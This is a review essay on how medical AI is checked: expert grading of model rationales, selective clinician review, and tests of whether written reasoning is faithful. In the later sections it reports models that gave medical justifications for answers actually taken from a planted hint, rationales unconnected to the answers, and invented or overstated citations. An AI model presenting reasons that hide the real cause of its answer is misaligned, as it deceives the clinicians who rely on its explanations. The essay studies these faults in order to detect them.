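Grading by hand took experts about 62 hours on average, so Zhou and colleagues also used another language model as a judge. They gave it the question, the rationale and one expert step at a time, and it decided whether the rationale supported that step. Its scores correlated well with the experts' (0.68 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect), and grading took about five hours. Without the expert steps, the judge had to work out what a good answer needed. The correlation then fell to between 0.01 and 0.27, and the judge gave all twelve models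 high marks, from 0.82 to 0.91. This is good evidence that expert reasoning adds something that an automatic grader lacked, at least with the judges of mid-2025.

The reasoning score is harder to interpret. MedGemma-27B, a fairly small medical model, had the best score, 0.76 by the experts' grading, yet only 38% of its answers were correct. OpenAI's o3 had a lower reasoning score but answered 69% correctly. Zhou and colleagues see this as proof that accuracy doesn't measure the quality of reasoning, since models can reason partly well and still answer wrongly, or reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. But the scoring formula may explain some of the gap between reasoning scores and accuracy. It counts the expert steps that appear in a rationale and subtracts nothing for false statements, which favors long rationales. Rationales that are short or take a different valid route lose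 points. The formula also counts every step equally, although the third step in the pneumonia case decides the treatment.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) address some of this in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*. They have a language model score each chain of reasoning on five qualities, including whether its steps connect and whether it covers everything necessary, with a heavy penalty for invented medical claims. To test the scoring, they planted faults in sound chains, much as Davis had done with MYCIN. They swapped steps, changed numbers or removed a key finding, and measured how far the score dropped. About 15% of the steps carried most of the information about a chain's quality, so an expert who knew which steps those were could read far less. Three clinical experts' ratings generally agreed with the automatic scores.

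Developers also train models called verifiers to check reasoning while another model is answering. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verifiers that score a whole answer from those that score each step, which can show where the reasoning went wrong. Most medical verifiers give only a score, and those that write a critique may invent facts in it. The paper's own verifier searches medical texts while checking the reasoning, then writes a critique and judges the whole chain right or wrong. Using it to help choose among up to 32 answers from a small model raised that model's accuracy by a relative 23.5% on one set of exam-style questions and a relative 32% on a harder set.

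This verifier learns from chains of reasoning that each carry a single label, correct or incorrect, so experts do not need to mark individual steps. This saves a great deal of expert time, but it moves the method back towards annotation, and a doctor who wants to know whether the critiques are sound still has to read some of them. Any step-by-step grading also helps only to the extent that the written steps accurately reflect what produced the answer.

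### Approving one behaviour at a time

A system may give good advice for some patients and poor advice for others, and a clinician at the bedside will find it hard to learn which. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians work through real past cases of sepsis with advice from a model called the AI Clinician. The model sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for each state.

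Seven of the clinicians ignored the model's advice, and two followed at least part of it in every decision. Most of the others accepted some parts and changed or postponed the rest. Explanations made clinicians more confident but not noticeably more likely to agree with the model. The clinicians also didn't trust the model more for one kind of patient than another, although its reliability could well differ between them.

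They quickly saw some of its faults. One of the fluid doses was 75 millilitres over four hours, which a participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". The developers had divided past doses into groups of equal size, and most four-hour periods in the records probably included little fluid, which would explain the low dose. A clinician who reviewed the list of possible doses beforehand could easily have pointed out that this one was too small.

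But some objections may have been mistaken. Several clinicians rejected advice to start vasopressors early because guidelines call for fluids first, and one reported "rapidly losing faith" in the system. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that some evidence supports early vasopressors. If experts could delete any recommendation that contradicted their training, they might delete the few that clinicians could learn from. London's example of radical mastectomy shows the same risk, since surgeons were also confident in the theory behind it.

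Sivaraman and colleagues propose that developers and experts pick out specific behaviours of a model and validate each one for a specific group of patients. One example might be the model's tendency to recommend less fluid for people with both sepsis and heart failure. Specialists would examine whether this makes sense and which patients it should cover, and a study would then test whether those patients do better. If they do, the hospital introduces that one recommendation and moves on to the next. This combines a knowledge check with the measured outcomes that the Validation View requires, and it would protect an unfamiliar but correct recommendation better than an expert veto. But it would be slow, and rare combinations of conditions might never have enough patients for a study.

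Sokol and colleagues think the problems start earlier, with the choice of what the model should predict. Two patients, one getting worse and one recovering, can have identical measurements at noon. A model that uses only the noon values gives both the same prediction, although one may soon need intensive care and the other is ready to go home. A doctor would ask whether each patient was getting better or worse. Labels can cause a similar problem. The current definition of sepsis in children requires a suspected infection, which in practice means that a doctor ordered a test for one, and doctors order too many of these tests. A model trained on such labels may partly learn which patients doctors tend to test.

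Sokol and colleagues also argue that most diagnostic errors come from how doctors put evidence together, and comparatively few from a lack of knowledge. A doctor may hold on to a first impression despite later results, or stop looking once one diagnosis seems to fit. A tool that simply gives a diagnosis does little to correct these habits and can strengthen them. They would have AI help with the reasoning itself, for instance by helping doctors weigh noisy and uncertain evidence. Checking would then be part of making the diagnosis instead of an extra task afterwards. Their paper doesn't test this approach on patients.

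### What gets in the way

All these methods need experts who have time to help and who understand what they are checking. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study, carried out in 2025, of a team whose three developers were building a chatbot to advise university lecturers on teaching. The experts were the university's own teaching consultants. This was a single project outside medicine, but hospital staff would recognise its difficulties.

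The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but that would have threatened the lecturers' trust in the service. Instead, 18 experts, paid by the hour, advised a simulated lecturer in writing, which produced just over 130 conversations. One expert could manage only two or three at a time before the questions became repetitive. The developers needed more training data, so they generated 1,000 artificial conversations modelled on the experts' conversations. They had no time to evaluate the artificial ones before using them.

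Next, the developers asked experts to grade the chatbot's replies. For each reply, an expert had to read the whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. This soon proved too tedious, so the developers, who lacked the experts' training, took over the grading, believing they had learned how the experts would judge. They also used a language model as a judge, but its scores could change when they reworded its instructions. The developers and the model did most of the checking, using standards that experts had helped write.

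In workshops, the experts also struggled to revise the criteria that the model judge would use, and several kept judging the chatbot by mistake. One recalled needing a while to work out "what we were actually evaluating". They understood the task better once they saw sample scores with the judge's explanations. One suggested changing the wording of a criterion to see how the score changed, but the developers had no tool for this.

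The older systems did better here. TEIRESIAS checked that a new rule fixed the case the physician was reviewing, and GAM Changer recalculates a model's accuracy as soon as someone edits one of its curves. Davis thought that a physician needed only a brief explanation of what a rule is and how the program uses it. So experts' limited grasp of AI is partly due to their tools, although no tool will let a radiologist follow the millions of numerical weights in an image classifier.

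Experts will also disagree about what knowledge a model should contain. Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists edit a model that predicts whether people will repay loans. The model gave slightly worse scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this was reasonable, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one to keep the relationship simple and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another participant would not change the scores without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that such a tool would let anyone add whatever relationship they wanted.

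Experts disagree about labels too, like those who differ over a faint clot. When a third expert settles a label, the dataset may keep only the final answer. GAM Changer instead saves every edit with the time and a note of the reason, and anyone can reverse it later. If two physicians disagree about the risk for people over 100, a colleague can read both arguments and look for evidence.

The hardest objection to answer is that checking takes too much of experts' time. One data scientist told Park and colleagues that the experts on a project could spare perhaps an hour a week. The researchers' remedy was to group similar texts and show experts one typical example from each group, so that a short session would cover most of the subject. Experts also need to check a model's knowledge only once for all patients, apart from updates. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a physician could review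 in an afternoon. But Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, and they examined only the most important terms for three patients. Checking reasoning takes even more time, because every new patient brings new steps to read.

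## The view that experts should not review every case

A doctor who reads every step of an AI's reasoning spends time that other patients need. If a radiologist takes three minutes to confirm each of 100 chest X-rays that software correctly called normal, those five hours of work don't change any patient's care. Stanford radiologist Nancy Pham told a 2025 conference that the volume of imaging is outgrowing the world's supply of radiologists, according to a special report by Cynthia Keen.

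Some people argue that review can do harm even when there is plenty of time for it. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel makes this case with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*. They think that keeping humans in the loop to correct AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". The physician Robert Wachter expects doctors aided by AI to provide the best care and AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and colleagues expect AI alone to do better than doctors aided by AI at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.

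*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) gives two reasons why a doctor's oversight might make an AI's results worse. The first is that people often override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and highly trained experts do so most. The second is that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill they would need to correct it. The essay cites pooled experiments in which human-AI teams did worse than AI alone when the AI outperformed the human. It also compares medicine with chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017. Medicine differs from chess, though, because a patient may mention an allergy that isn't in the notes, while everything that matters in chess is on the board.

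Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and they predict only that AI could work alone in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

### How well AI does alone

A Harvard-led team tested OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and its successor o1 in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). Most of the experiments used written cases, but one used the records of randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. For three points in each patient's stay, o1 and two senior doctors listed the most likely diagnoses from the same information. Two other doctors graded the lists and usually couldn't tell which ones a human had written.

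The study appeared in *Science* in 2026. At triage, when staff first assess a patient, o1 gave the right diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for doctors, according to a table in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026). The difference is about nine patients. In the earlier version, with 79 cases, o1's lead over the better doctor shrank from 11 percentage points at triage to 4 at admission, when more information was available. The model received only text, and its answers didn't affect anyone's care. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go, and an exact diagnosis can often wait.

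Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator also had to choose what to ask. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model has the case file and reveals findings only on request. If the file lacks a requested result, it generates one that fits the case. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

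The orchestrator has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likeliest diagnoses, one picks the tests that would best separate them, and one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth questions expensive tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. One case involved a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. With the panel, it considered toxins in the hospital from the start and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted swallowing it, and o3 reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

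*Science* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026. The orchestrator solved 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for doctors who couldn't, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and doctors scored 47%. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) points out that the language model inside the system accounts for much of this performance, and that the panel added little in emergency cases.

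The doctors in this comparison were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. The journal's cases included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system diagnoses a disease in healthy people. A system that suspected something rare in everybody might do well on these cases and badly in family practice. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments.

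*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists similar results from 2026. Requesting information as it went, an AI agent correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 past emergency cases, compared with 78.1% for ten physicians. In simulated consultations with actors, graders found 95% of a Google system's first-visit treatment plans appropriate, compared with 72% of those from family doctors, who had to use an unfamiliar text chat. Both systems ran on models from 2024, so newer models would probably do better.

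### When review lowers accuracy

These studies show that AI alone can beat doctors alone on many written cases. Whether a doctor's review would lower the AI's accuracy depends on two other quantities, which the studies don't measure. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and *o* the share of its right answers that the clinician changes to wrong ones. After review, the right answers are those that the clinician left alone plus the errors that the clinician fixed:

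accuracy after review = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Review therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than a × o.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and the clinician reviewing its answers corrects 40% of the wrong ones but makes 5% of the right ones wrong. Among 1,000 patients, the AI gets 900 right. The clinician makes 45 of those wrong and corrects 40 of the 100 errors, which leaves 895 right. Review lowers accuracy slightly, from 90% to 89.5%, even though the clinician is fairly careful, because the AI gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

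| AI accuracy | How many times larger *c* must be than *o* | Most right answers a clinician who fixes 40% of errors can spoil before review lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2 | 20% |
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

Review could easily help at o1's accuracy in emergency triage. At 99% accuracy, almost nobody could override correct answers rarely enough for review to help, unless they also caught nearly every error. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical may not help, because they will probably both catch more errors (*c*) and override more correct answers (*o*). People and machines tend to fail differently, which favours review. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that radiologists' errors often come from tiredness or distraction, while AI errors often come from unfamiliar data or missing context, so the two overlap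 only partly.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. In the example, review fixes 40 errors and creates 45. If the 40 are missed lung clots and the 45 are unnecessary scans, the hospital should keep the reviewer. If the clinician instead fixes 40 unnecessary scans and sends home 45 people with clots, review does far more harm than the small drop in accuracy suggests. Review does more good than harm only if the errors it fixes are, on average, more than 1.125 times (45 ÷ 40) as harmful as those it creates.

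Measured accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model is safe to use without expert review of every case. In NOHARM, a test of 31 language models on 100 real requests from family doctors for specialist advice, the models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. The models' safety was only moderately related to their scores on tests of medical knowledge.

### Dividing the cases

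Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol also doubt that doctors should work through every case alongside an AI, though they don't want AI to take over completely. In a *New York Times* essay quoted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), they wrote that the expectation that combining the two would help "might prove to be incorrect". Rajpurkar told *Radiology Today* that radiologists who read scans with AI sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes dismiss its valid findings. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," he said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

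In an editorial in *Radiology*, Rajpurkar and Topol propose three ways to divide work between AI and radiologists. The AI can go first, for instance by assembling the relevant history from a patient's records before the radiologist reads the scan. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that they think AI must handle context much better before this approach can spread widely. The radiologist can also go first, and the AI can then turn detailed findings into a short report with recommendations. In the third arrangement, AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest. An AI might clear normal scans by itself and pass on only the abnormal ones. A hospital could switch between these arrangements, using AI first for chest X-rays overnight and doctors first when teaching trainees.

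Rajpurkar and Topol would divide cases by how complex and how clear they are. One way is to sort them by the AI's own confidence. Suppose the AI in the example above has high confidence in its answers for 800 of the 1,000 patients, and 776 of those answers are right. It has low confidence for the other 200, and only 124 of those answers are right. If the same clinician reviews only those 200 patients, they change about 6 right answers to wrong ones and correct about 30 wrong ones. The total number of right answers is then 924, compared with 900 for the AI alone and 895 when the clinician reviews everyone, and the clinician reviews a fifth as many patients.

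Sending experts only the cases that the AI is unsure about works only if the AI is unsure where it is likely to be wrong. A classifier whose training labels left out small clots will miss them while reporting high confidence, and no radiologist will see those scans. A hospital can look for such errors by having an expert read a random sample of the scans that the AI cleared alone. These should be mixed in with ordinary scans, so that the expert doesn't know which ones the AI cleared. If the AI were missing disease in 1% of cleared scans, a perfect reader would have only a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of finding no misses among 300. A clean audit of 300 scans is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 scans, and checking for rare but deadly errors may take more scans than a hospital can afford to have read.

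The hospital can also monitor the whole system, for example by counting how many patients return with a clot after the AI cleared their scan, or by checking whether the share of cleared scans jumps when a new scanner arrives. The physician Sumant Ranji replies to Emanuel and colleagues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, arguing that medicine's decades of work on improving quality give reason for caution. Hospitals traditionally judge quality by their staff and equipment, the care they deliver, and patient outcomes, but the studies of AI working alone provide little evidence about outcomes.

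Someone also has to decide which systems may work unsupervised. Rajpurkar suggests having independent bodies certify AI for clinical use, in addition to the US regulator's safety checks. Emanuel and Wachter disagree about whether AI will do better without doctors, but according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, both have joined Alon Bergman in calling for AI to be licensed much as doctors are.

### Who answers for the treatment

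John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, insists that "physicians have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, a senior author of the Harvard-led study of o1, give a more detailed reply in a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records, but argue that clinicians must keep making the treatment decisions, however accurate AI becomes.

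Parsons and Rodman's argument starts from the difference between identifying a disease and deciding what to do about it, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Guidelines come from studies of particular populations, and many patients have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. Suppose the 52-year-old woman has a small lung clot, usually treated with blood thinners, but a stomach ulcer bled badly last month. Some patients in her position would accept the risk of another bleed, and others would rather wait and have more scans. Parsons and Rodman think a good doctor will often depart from the textbook answer, but "someone must answer for that deviation". They think a clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to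 lose".

The break-even condition can't settle decisions like this one, because it only works when there is a right answer. The Google system's 95% score for appropriate plans doesn't refute Parsons and Rodman either, because a plan can look appropriate to a grader and still be wrong for the patient. But accountability can also distort decisions, as when a doctor who fears blame orders a scan the patient doesn't need.

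Their position also limits how much time a hospital can save. They say that ownership is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision", so a doctor who signs treatment plans without reading them isn't accountable in their sense. Their position would still allow AI to clear normal scans alone, because most of them lead to no treatment. When the AI finds a clot, the doctor has to choose a treatment for a diagnosis that perhaps no human has checked. The doctor must then either trust the diagnosis or look at the scan.

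## Whether the reasoning an AI writes can be checked

If a language model made the diagnosis, the doctor can also check the rationale it wrote. This works well when the answer is wrong and one of the steps is plainly false, but less well when a right answer rests on wrong reasons, or when the written reasons are sound but played no part in producing the answer.

### Right answers, wrong reasons

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had it describe the image, recall the relevant medical facts and then reason its way to one of five answers. Nine physicians, each working in their own specialty, checked these three parts against the journal's official explanations.

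GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians who couldn't look anything up. But the physicians found a flaw in the rationale behind 35.5% of its correct answers. Errors in reading the image were the most common, appearing in 27.2% of the correct answers, compared with 12.4% for errors in reasoning and 8.9% for errors in medical facts. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis without recognising that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause. Multiple choice makes it easier to reach the right answer with a flawed rationale, since a model that misreads part of an image may still identify enough to rule out the other four answers.

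Later models have overtaken GPT-4V, and only one physician graded each question. When more physicians graded 34 of the questions, their agreement on the image descriptions was moderate (0.47 after allowing for chance, where 1 is perfect). In specialties where the physician had answered more questions correctly, the physician also found more flaws (rank correlation 0.92, though across only nine specialties). So the weaker physicians may have overlooked some flaws, even with the official explanation in front of them.

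*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning worse. The paper examines distillation, a common way to build a small model by training it to imitate solutions written by a larger one, the teacher. In the study, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was trained this way using questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, based on its most common answer in 64 attempts at each question. But the share of its reasoning steps that contained a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. The teacher's rate was 17.3%.

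The main judge of these steps was a language model, Kimi-K2.6. It received the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, and marked a step as wrong if any claim in it was wrong. The researchers don't treat its percentages as true error rates, and other judges gave different percentages. The increase in errors from the original model to the distilled one is better established than the exact rates, because two clinical experts also found it when they labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. Each expert found errors in about 23% of the original model's steps and 36% of the distilled model's.

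On one question, both versions picked the correct answer and explained why another option was wrong. The original model's explanation was accurate, but the distilled model's explanation confused the kidneys' ability to dilute urine with their ability to concentrate it. This error would not lower an exam score, but a doctor who believed it could misinterpret a later patient's urine test.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from questions the model had nearly got right before training. In 123 of the 159 answers that training corrected, the right answer had already been the runner-up in the vote, so a small shift was enough. Explanations are much harder to get right, because every sentence needs its own facts and the answer key covers none of them. The small model had learned its teacher model's writing style but not all of its knowledge. Steps that proposed or weighed possible diagnoses deteriorated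 most, with the error rate found by the judge rising from 31% to 62%.

The error rate rose even on questions that both versions answered correctly, from 22.1% to 37.5%. The distilled model wrote about seven steps per question, so a typical right answer came with two or three faulty steps. Developers who train the next model only on rationales with correct answers would therefore pass on many of these errors. The wording is also little help in spotting them, since the distilled model used cautious phrases about as often as before.

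The effect was smaller in larger models (from 22.8% to 30.6% in one four times the size), and a weaker starting model improved in both accuracy and reasoning. The finding therefore concerns one common way of making compact models, the kind a hospital might run on its own computers, and may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Researchers use perturbation tests to check whether a rationale is faithful, because reading it can't show this. They change something the reasoning should depend on and see whether the reasoning and the answer change too. DeGrave's altered photographs of skin spots worked on the same principle.

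*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one example in which Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, answered a question about which of four drugs prevents acute mountain sickness. It correctly chose acetazolamide and explained that the drug prevents altitude sickness. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic", which made the question about a different condition that develops in people who live at high altitude for years. The model still chose acetazolamide, and its new explanation was still about acute mountain sickness.

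Xu and colleagues collected about 364,000 answers from 14 models in this way. In the main test, they changed a patient's age or sex, reversed a finding (from "reports fever" to "does not report fever") or replaced a word such as "mild" with "severe". In 72.9% of cases, the written reasoning didn't mention the new detail and the answer didn't change, which they call decoupling. The figure covers only the 11 open models, because they hadn't stored the reasoning of the three commercial ones, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

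In another test, the researchers deleted, shortened or reordered each model's reasoning steps and had it continue from the altered text. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models. But the models could still see the question, so they may have worked out the answer again. The researchers also had nine of the open models answer without writing any reasoning, and the typical model did about as well as it had with reasoning.

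The 72.9% is not the share of rationales that are unfaithful. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and both thought the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them. For example, acetazolamide may well be the best of the four drugs for chronic mountain sickness too. So the models were usually right to keep their answer, and a doctor who noticed a patient's new age and thought it irrelevant might not mention it either. But it is still an error when a model restores the old word and reasons about the wrong disease.

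The models were also mostly small or old. All the questions were multiple choice, which take less reasoning to answer than an open question about a real patient. Of the 75 changed answers that the two clinicians rated, both judged 10 to be harmful. In one, a model reclassified a probable case of sepsis as non-urgent after the patient's age or sex was changed.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three larger commercial models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 exam questions. For each step of its reasoning, the model had to quote the phrase in the question that the step relied on. The researchers then blacked out these phrases one at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only 10% to 12% of the steps.

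The other steps may still have mattered, because a model that uses several pieces of evidence for the same conclusion can lose one without changing its answer. One test question describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. He has Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but his several hospital stays for bacterial infections were still in the next sentence, so the model lost almost no information.

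The same thing would happen with reasoning that is certainly faithful. A program that only adds up the Wells score would give the 52-year-old woman from the earlier example 6 points for three items and recommend an immediate scan, as it does for any total above 4.

| What the tester removes | Score | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | Scan now |
| Fast pulse | 4.5 | Scan now |
| Earlier clot | 4.5 | Scan now |
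| No likelier diagnosis | 3 | Blood test first |
| Fast pulse and earlier clot | 3 | Blood test first |

This program used all three steps and nothing else, but only one of them matters by the researchers' criterion. Removing steps in pairs shows that the pulse and the earlier clot mattered too. Jiang and colleagues point out in their review of scoring rubrics that removing one step at a time can't distinguish a step the model didn't need from one that duplicates the remaining steps.

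Another reason Afolabi and colleagues doubt the rationales is that removing a phrase corrected 14% to 31% of the wrong answers but spoiled only 5% to 11% of the right ones. They take this as a sign that many of the steps weren't needed. But each model had answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrongly, so there was little to correct. Over all the questions, removing phrases lowered accuracy, as it should if the phrases were useful.

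Their experiment with hints is much more convincing. They added a line to each question that named one of the options as the correct answer. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 followed it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. Redundant evidence can't explain this, because only the hint had changed. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of its explanations. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never did, and instead gave medical reasons for an answer they had taken from the hint. Claude followed the wrong hint equally often whether or not it mentioned it.

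Many doctors would write "probably anxiety" in a referral. If a model picks up that suggestion and writes a medical argument for it, the next doctor may take the argument for an independent opinion. The experiment didn't test hints this mild. It used "the correct answer is B", which few doctors would type and which models may treat as an instruction from the user. Another irrelevant cue had little effect on the models, which hardly ever picked B wrongly when B was the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt.

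It would be convenient if faithful reasoning and correct answers went together, because hospitals could then use accuracy as a guide to both. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, found the opposite. They had six models answer 150 exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. Then they removed each concept from the question, asked again and calculated:

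faithfulness score = concepts whose removal changed the answer ÷ concepts named

The score averaged 0.233, so fewer than a quarter of the concepts made a difference by themselves. It was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often get the right answer by a shortcut and then add plausible medical reasons.

Redundancy could also produce this pattern. In an easy case, all the findings point to the same disease, so the model gets it right and no single finding is decisive. In a difficult case, the model is less certain, and any change to the case may change its answer. The scores were lowest on the easy questions. An uncertain model may also change its answer when the same question is repeated. When the researchers repeated unchanged questions ten times, the models were consistent in 73% to 96% of their answers, depending on the model, so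 some concepts may have been labelled "causal" by chance.

A doctor who asks for the reasons behind an answer wants the findings that led to it, but a concept can pass the paper's test without being one. In the paper's example, GPT-4o-mini had to predict what medical tests would find in a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, and it chose low parathyroid hormone. Three of the five concepts it named passed, but one was its diagnosis, DiGeorge syndrome, and another was the answer it had picked.

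Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 9% of the concepts behind them. If a hospital asks a second AI to confirm the first one's answer, the two may therefore agree for different reasons. But the 9% figure may exaggerate the difference between models, since a single model's concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it answered the same question again.

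There is also some evidence that the written steps affect the answer. Jiang, Peng and colleagues stopped their distilled model at different points in its reasoning and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. Before writing anything, it gave its answer a probability of 0.64 on average, and this fell to 0.49 at the lowest point along the way. Such a drop would be unlikely if the answer had been fixed beforehand and the steps only justified it. However, the model settled on an answer after fewer than two steps on average, so much of the text came after that point.

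The hint experiment shows that large commercial models can omit the real cause of an answer from their rationale. No one yet knows how often they do this in ordinary patient cases, which contain no planted hint.

### Whether the sources support the claims

Many medical AI systems cite guidelines or studies, so doctors can check an answer against its sources. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), the physician Sam Ashoo describes three levels of checking: whether the source exists and contains what the AI attributes to it, whether the AI has interpreted it correctly, and whether the overall conclusion follows and suits the patient.

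Suppose an AI tells the 52-year-old woman's doctor that she doesn't need a scan because a normal D-dimer makes a lung clot unlikely, and cites the American College of Cardiology's guideline. The guideline exists and contains that advice, so the source is correct. But the advice applies only to patients whose probability of a clot is below 50%, and if the AI leaves this out, it has misinterpreted the guideline. Another AI might include the condition but put her probability at 20% because it overlooked her earlier clot. She would then go home without the scan she needs, even though the AI's source and interpretation were both correct.

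Checking that a source exists is the easiest of these checks, and it is still necessary. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) examined references that three models supplied on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes. It found that 8% of DeepSeek-V3's references were made up, compared with 27% of GPT-5.3's and 50% of Grok-4's. Many others were real but contained errors.

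A false reference can also be a sign that the answer is wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a study of GPT-5 on an exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons, found made-up or misrepresented references in 50% of the wrong answers and 15.9% of the right ones. GPT-5 got about 22% of the exam wrong. If these rates hold for the whole exam, an answer with a false reference has a 47% chance of being wrong. Sound references are some reassurance, but an answer with only sound references would still have a 14% chance of being wrong.

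Giving a model real documents to work from eliminates most invented sources, but the sources it cites still don't always support its statements. In an early test described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the sources cited by GPT-4 with a search tool did not support 30% of its statements.

A newer approach has the model copy out the exact words that support each claim, so that the doctor doesn't have to search a whole guideline. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models this way on 222 questions about four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Software can check whether a quotation is genuine, and most models supplied a genuine quotation for over 90% of their claims. But even the best models' quotations fully supported only 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations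 fully supported only 37.1%.

Usually the claim was more detailed than the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised telling a pregnant patient about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but didn't mention the 12th week. Less often, a model made a recommendation sound stronger than it was, or extended it from one group of patients to everybody. A doctor who sees that the quotation is genuine could easily miss these differences.

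Claude Opus 5 had mostly relied on the guideline but quoted too little of it. When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections it had read, they found full support for enough of its remaining claims to bring the total to 85.1%. Telling the models explicitly to support every part of a claim helped most of them. A language model judged the support, but it agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims. The test was easier than real practice because a language model had written the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines should contain the answers.

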